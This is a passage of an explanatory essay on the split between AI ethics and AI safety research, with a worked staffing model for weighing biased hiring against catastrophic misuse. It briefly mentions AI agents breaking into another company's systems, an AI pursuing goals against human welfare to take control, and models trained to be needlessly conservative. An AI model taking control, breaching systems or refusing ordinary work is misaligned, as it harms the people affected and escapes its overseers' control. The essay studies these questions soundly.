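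The study also warns that contact between the groups depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered the figure to 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds the same division in what papers discuss. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and classes 95.4% as "disengaged", meaning that they did not seriously engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. Only 59 papers did both, while 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

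A language model assigned these labels. Its agreement with the researchers was only moderate at first, and improved after the researchers read its reasons and changed some of their own scores. "Disengaged" is a strong word for many of these papers, because someone writing about a faster way to detect corrupted data may have no reason to discuss the other field.

The two fields share many problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether tests measure what they are meant to, how models behave on unfamiliar data, and how people misuse them. Racial injustice and the right to challenge an automated decision appear almost only in ethics papers, while collusion between AI agents and systems that improve themselves appear almost only in safety papers. In the few papers that cover both fields, researchers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, which is the first step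 of the third link. Their agreement makes the idea more plausible, but it doesn't measure competition's effects.

Co-authorship depends on training, funding and conferences, so researchers who don't write papers together may still study harms with the same cause. Heart and lung specialists publish mostly with their own colleagues, yet smoking causes disease in both organs. Similarly, a rushed release could lead to both bias and severe harm, even if the researchers who study them have never met. Shared topics do not prove a shared cause either. Both fields use methods for looking inside models, but the same method can be used to study problems with different causes.

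The separation may help explain why there is so little evidence for all three links. A study of whether the same companies fail at both fairness and weapons safety would need people who know how to measure each. Testing the accumulative hypothesis would require research on how multiple AI systems fail together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this among the 163 that engaged with both fields or combined their concerns.

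## How should a company divide its effort?

Researchers who study everyday harms and those who study catastrophes mostly work separately, and some suspect the other group of taking money and attention that their own subject needs. If so, a company that hires a biosecurity specialist may end up with one fewer fairness tester. But concern about one kind of harm may instead lead a company to do more about both.

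### Does concern about one harm crowd out another?

Roytburg and Miller call this suspicion the "distraction argument", which holds that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks diverts funding, talent and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised communities. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the argument assumes total resources are fixed. Suppose a company has 50 people on fairness and 50 on severe harms, and its board responds to a frightening cyberattack by putting 70 on severe harms. If the total stays at 100, only 30 remain on fairness. But the board might also respond by raising the total to 130, and then 60 people could work on fairness, ten more than before.

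The best evidence so far is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online survey experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short introduction. A second group saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the writing was similar across subjects.

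Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about human survival affected these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
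| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their P values because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four would look significant by chance.

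The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, but there is no consistent evidence that they made people less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of such an effect was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

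*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is right, because participants can rate one risk highly without lowering their rating of another. Someone can give bias a 9 and extinction an 8, but an executive with money for one new post has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of pressure from investors, regulators and colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and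 expertise. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit, though the public may have remained as worried about it as before.

Häggström describes two earlier studies that he considers preliminary. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after existential risk became major news in spring 2023, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of that year. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on ethical problems. Grunewald's result comes closer to measuring resources, but ChatGPT is an obvious rival explanation for it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused the surge in interest and investment, which then led to more concern about existential risk. ChatGPT could have drawn attention to bias in the same way.

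None of this measures a company's budget. A company could check its own records to see whether its fairness team shrank when its severe-harm team grew, and whether their combined size changed. Until companies publish such records, it would be premature to assume either way about whether the two teams compete.

### Put the worst outcomes first

Even with a growing budget, a company has to decide where to assign its next employee. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this remark to criticise it.

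Häggström, who says he sympathizes with the safety side, argues that the danger may be real. His premises are that people can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take control of the world, that companies may do so fairly soon, and that the machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its designers make sure it shares human values. If these premises are true, safety work is critical because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues from ordinary risk management that a very severe outcome deserves attention even when it seems unlikely. It also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

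Companies can now test real models for dangerous cyber abilities, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. These developments weaken the usual reply that the danger is too distant for anyone to work on productively. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a version of that argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The severity of a problem doesn't settle where a manager should place one more person. Extinction is plainly worse than biased hiring, but the hundredth person working on severe harms may achieve little, while the first person working on fairness may find a fault that affects thousands of applicants. The case for prioritizing severe harms must also include an estimate of how likely they are, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe could justify using the whole budget.

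### Put present and unequal harms first

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject this ranking. They trace the drive to build highly capable AI to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call "TESCREAL" after the movements' initials. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that a focus on future existential threats hides the harm that AI already does. Silva and Oduro add that counting only threats to all of humanity as existential excludes harm to Black people alone.

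In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. Even if the history behind the label is accurate, it can't show whether a danger is real. An engineer doesn't need any view about the far future to want to stop a model from attacking hospitals.

The case for working on present harms is stronger without the genealogy. Researchers have already documented these harms, so a company knows it is working on a real problem. The victims are often people who have little power over the company and gain little from its products. Making them wait until speculative risks are dealt with results in what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Anyone who thinks society owes most to its worst-off members therefore has a reason to work on fairness regardless of how likely a catastrophe is.

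One weakness is that a severe harm could also fall hardest on the worst off. In an epidemic, people in crowded homes who can't work remotely are likely to suffer more than executives. If a company neglected pandemic risks to protect disadvantaged people, it might fail those same people. Documentation can also mislead, because researchers can only document harm that has already happened.

The two camps may disagree less than their quotations suggest. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that superhuman AI is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Häggström quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Hinton says that both "need to be confronted urgently".

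Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also avoid the extremes in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They want the debate to focus on accountability instead of artificial general intelligence and longtermism, but say they take long-term risks seriously.

### Share tools and teams

Others think the choice itself is partly a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people who divide AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" run four questions together:

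- whether the work concerns today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether it concerns immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

The answer to each question is a matter of degree, and the answers can come in any combination. For example, a hiring algorithm in use today could create inequality that lasts for generations. A company with one team for present harms and another for future catastrophes might assign this problem to neither.

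Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend clearer language and more collaboration, not merged teams. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise argue that the two sets of issues have many connections, so each group of researchers has reason to take the other's work seriously. Teams also have a practical reason to share work, because much of it is the same. Staff who check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure can help both the fairness team and the weapons team. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this is the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together. They also warn that if one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, problems that involve both can go unnoticed.

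But sharing has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical result that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. A shared team would still have to decide which goal to sacrifice. Technical work also rarely combines ethics and safety at present. Of the 59 papers that seriously combined the two, none dealt with resistance to attack, a subject of about 20% of the papers that kept to one field. A shared team may also spend most of its time on whichever problem is currently producing complaints.

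Some safety researchers also object that companies now use the language of safety for avoiding offensive output. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries that when companies use alignment techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people annoyed by those systems may turn against alignment as a whole, including the work meant to stop an AI system from killing people. He says this has already begun to happen on a small scale.

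Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agrees with this warning but rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term uses. A technique that stops a model from telling racist jokes may also help stop it from giving weapons advice. A company can use the technique for both and publish separate results for each, but it shouldn't report fewer racist jokes as progress on weapons advice.

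### Treat the law as a minimum

A company can also meet its legal duties first and use judgement only to divide the remaining effort. If the law requires a lender to avoid discrimination, its managers are not allowed to close the fair-lending unit because they think cyberattacks matter more. Legal duties also protect staff whose work doesn't attract customers, and they settle some questions that philosophers may never agree on.

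The legal minimum reflects politics as well as harm. American enforcement on disparate impact has weakened without evidence that discrimination became less serious, while the new laws on severe harm let companies write many of their own rules. Laws also seldom specify how many people a company needs for this work. Managers may therefore treat the minimum as the whole job, especially when money is short.

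This position fits with the others. A company can meet its duties first, share tools where tests show that they work, and then debate severity and fairness when it assigns its remaining staff. To assign them, it needs a way to compare how much one more person would reduce each harm.

### An example with 100 staff

Suppose the developer that supplies the imagined jobs website has 100 people to divide between two harms. Harm A is unfair treatment of job applicants, and harm B is a catastrophic attack carried out with the model's help. All the numbers are invented. For each harm, the loss the company should still expect after assigning x people is:

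remaining expected loss = L × e^(−kx)

L is the expected loss with nobody working on the harm, e is about 2.718, and k describes how effective each person is. For A, L is 100 and k is 0.05, so each additional person removes about 5% of the remaining loss. Work on B is harder, so k is 0.01 and each additional person removes about 1%. An attack would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, so L for B is 1,000 if the probability of an attack is 0.1%, and 100 if it is 0.01%.

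One more person prevents a loss of roughly k times whatever remains. The best division makes this amount the same for both harms, because otherwise the company could do better by moving someone. If x people work on A and 100 − x on B, then:

0.05 × 100 × e^(−0.05x) = 0.01 × L_B × e^(−0.01(100 − x))

L_B is the value of L for harm B. Solving for x, with ln as the natural logarithm, gives:

x = (1 + ln(500 / L_B)) / 0.06

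The value of x is about 5 if the probability is 0.1% and about 43 if it is 0.01%. Above roughly 0.14%, the formula would assign nobody to A.

If the company thinks probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, it can use their average, 0.055%, which puts about 15 people on A. The table shows the total remaining loss from both harms under each choice.

| Staff on A | Staff on B | Loss if the probability is 0.1% | Loss if the probability is 0.01% |
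|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 465 | 117 |
| 15 | 85 | 475 | 90 |
| 43 | 57 | 577 | 68 |

The middle choice is never the best of the three, but its expected loss is always close to the lowest in absolute terms. By contrast, a company that puts 43 people on A and is wrong about the probability has an expected loss 112 units higher than necessary.

If the company needs at least 20 people on A to meet its legal duties, the total at the higher probability rises from 465 to 486. At the lower probability, this minimum changes nothing because the company would have assigned 43 people to A anyway.

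### When some work serves both harms

Some staff might reduce both harms, for example by building a monitoring system that detects both unfair answers and attempts to plan an attack. Suppose such a person is 60% as effective on each harm as a specialist in that harm. When effort is divided in the best way, one more specialist is worth the same on either harm, so the shared worker is worth 60% + 60% = 120% of a specialist. Shared work is worth starting whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

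With these figures, the best plan at the lower probability puts 89 people on shared work, 11 on B alone and none on A alone. The total remaining loss falls from 68 to about 59. At the higher probability, the best plan puts only 21 people on shared work and 79 on B alone, because B is so much larger that most staff are still more useful as specialists. The loss falls from 465 to about 453.

The percentages can also be negative. A filter against B might wrongly block people who write in a minority dialect, which would make A worse. If someone working on that filter is fully effective on B but sets A back by 20% of what a specialist would contribute, they are worth only 80% of a specialist overall. Studies of whether one safety measure improves or worsens another have had different results for different models, so a company would have to measure these percentages itself.

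### What the numbers leave out

The example puts unfair treatment and mass death on one scale, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other. If managers decide that unfair treatment is twice as bad as they first thought, about 12 people move from B to A. If they decide it is ten times as bad, about 38 move, the same number as for a tenfold change in the probability of an attack. A company that publishes such a calculation should therefore publish the weights it chose and ask people who might suffer either harm what they think of those weights.

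The probability of an attack is also far less certain than the example suggests, and could be well outside the 0.01% to 0.1% range. The effectiveness of staff is just as hard to know. If each person on B removed only 0.2% of the remaining loss instead of 1%, the formula would assign about 21 people to A at the higher probability, instead of 5. Even when a harm is enormous, the next employee may be more useful elsewhere if nobody knows how to reduce it.

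Another problem with the smooth curve is that five people may be too few to run a fairness programme. They might test one product properly and leave ten others untested. The company may need a minimum team for each harm before the formula is useful.

Staff also can't move freely between harms, because auditing a hiring tool and testing whether a model helps with a dangerous virus require different expertise. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. Co-authorship is only a rough guide to skills, but it suggests that few people have practice in both fields. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing the next few hires than for reassigning 38 people when an estimate changes. Engineers who build monitoring or testing software are probably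 easier to move.

The company also chooses the total of 100 employees, so fairness and severe harms have to compete for those posts only if it has decided not to hire more people. One more employee would prevent a loss of about 3.9 units at the higher probability and about 0.6 at the lower one. If employing someone costs the equivalent of one unit, the company should hire more people in the first case and has too many in the second.

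The most serious objection is moral. The formula only adds up losses. At the higher probability, it leaves 78% of the unfair treatment in place because the company can prevent more loss elsewhere. Many people believe, and laws often provide, that an applicant has a right not to lose a job because of her sex or race, and that a company may not trade this right for a slightly lower risk to everyone else.

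A company that accepts such a right should set a limit on A before it does any calculation. If the limit is a remaining loss of 20, at least 33 people must work on A. At the higher probability, the expected loss from unfair treatment then falls from 78 to 19, but the expected loss from an attack rises from 387 to 512, so the total rises from 465 to 531. People who defend this right should acknowledge this increase, since the people an attack would kill have a claim to protection too.

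The developer could also respect either claim without adding staff. It could ban the use of its model in hiring, or withhold a model that might help with an attack. Either decision would reduce its sales, but neither would require it to take staff off work on the other harm.
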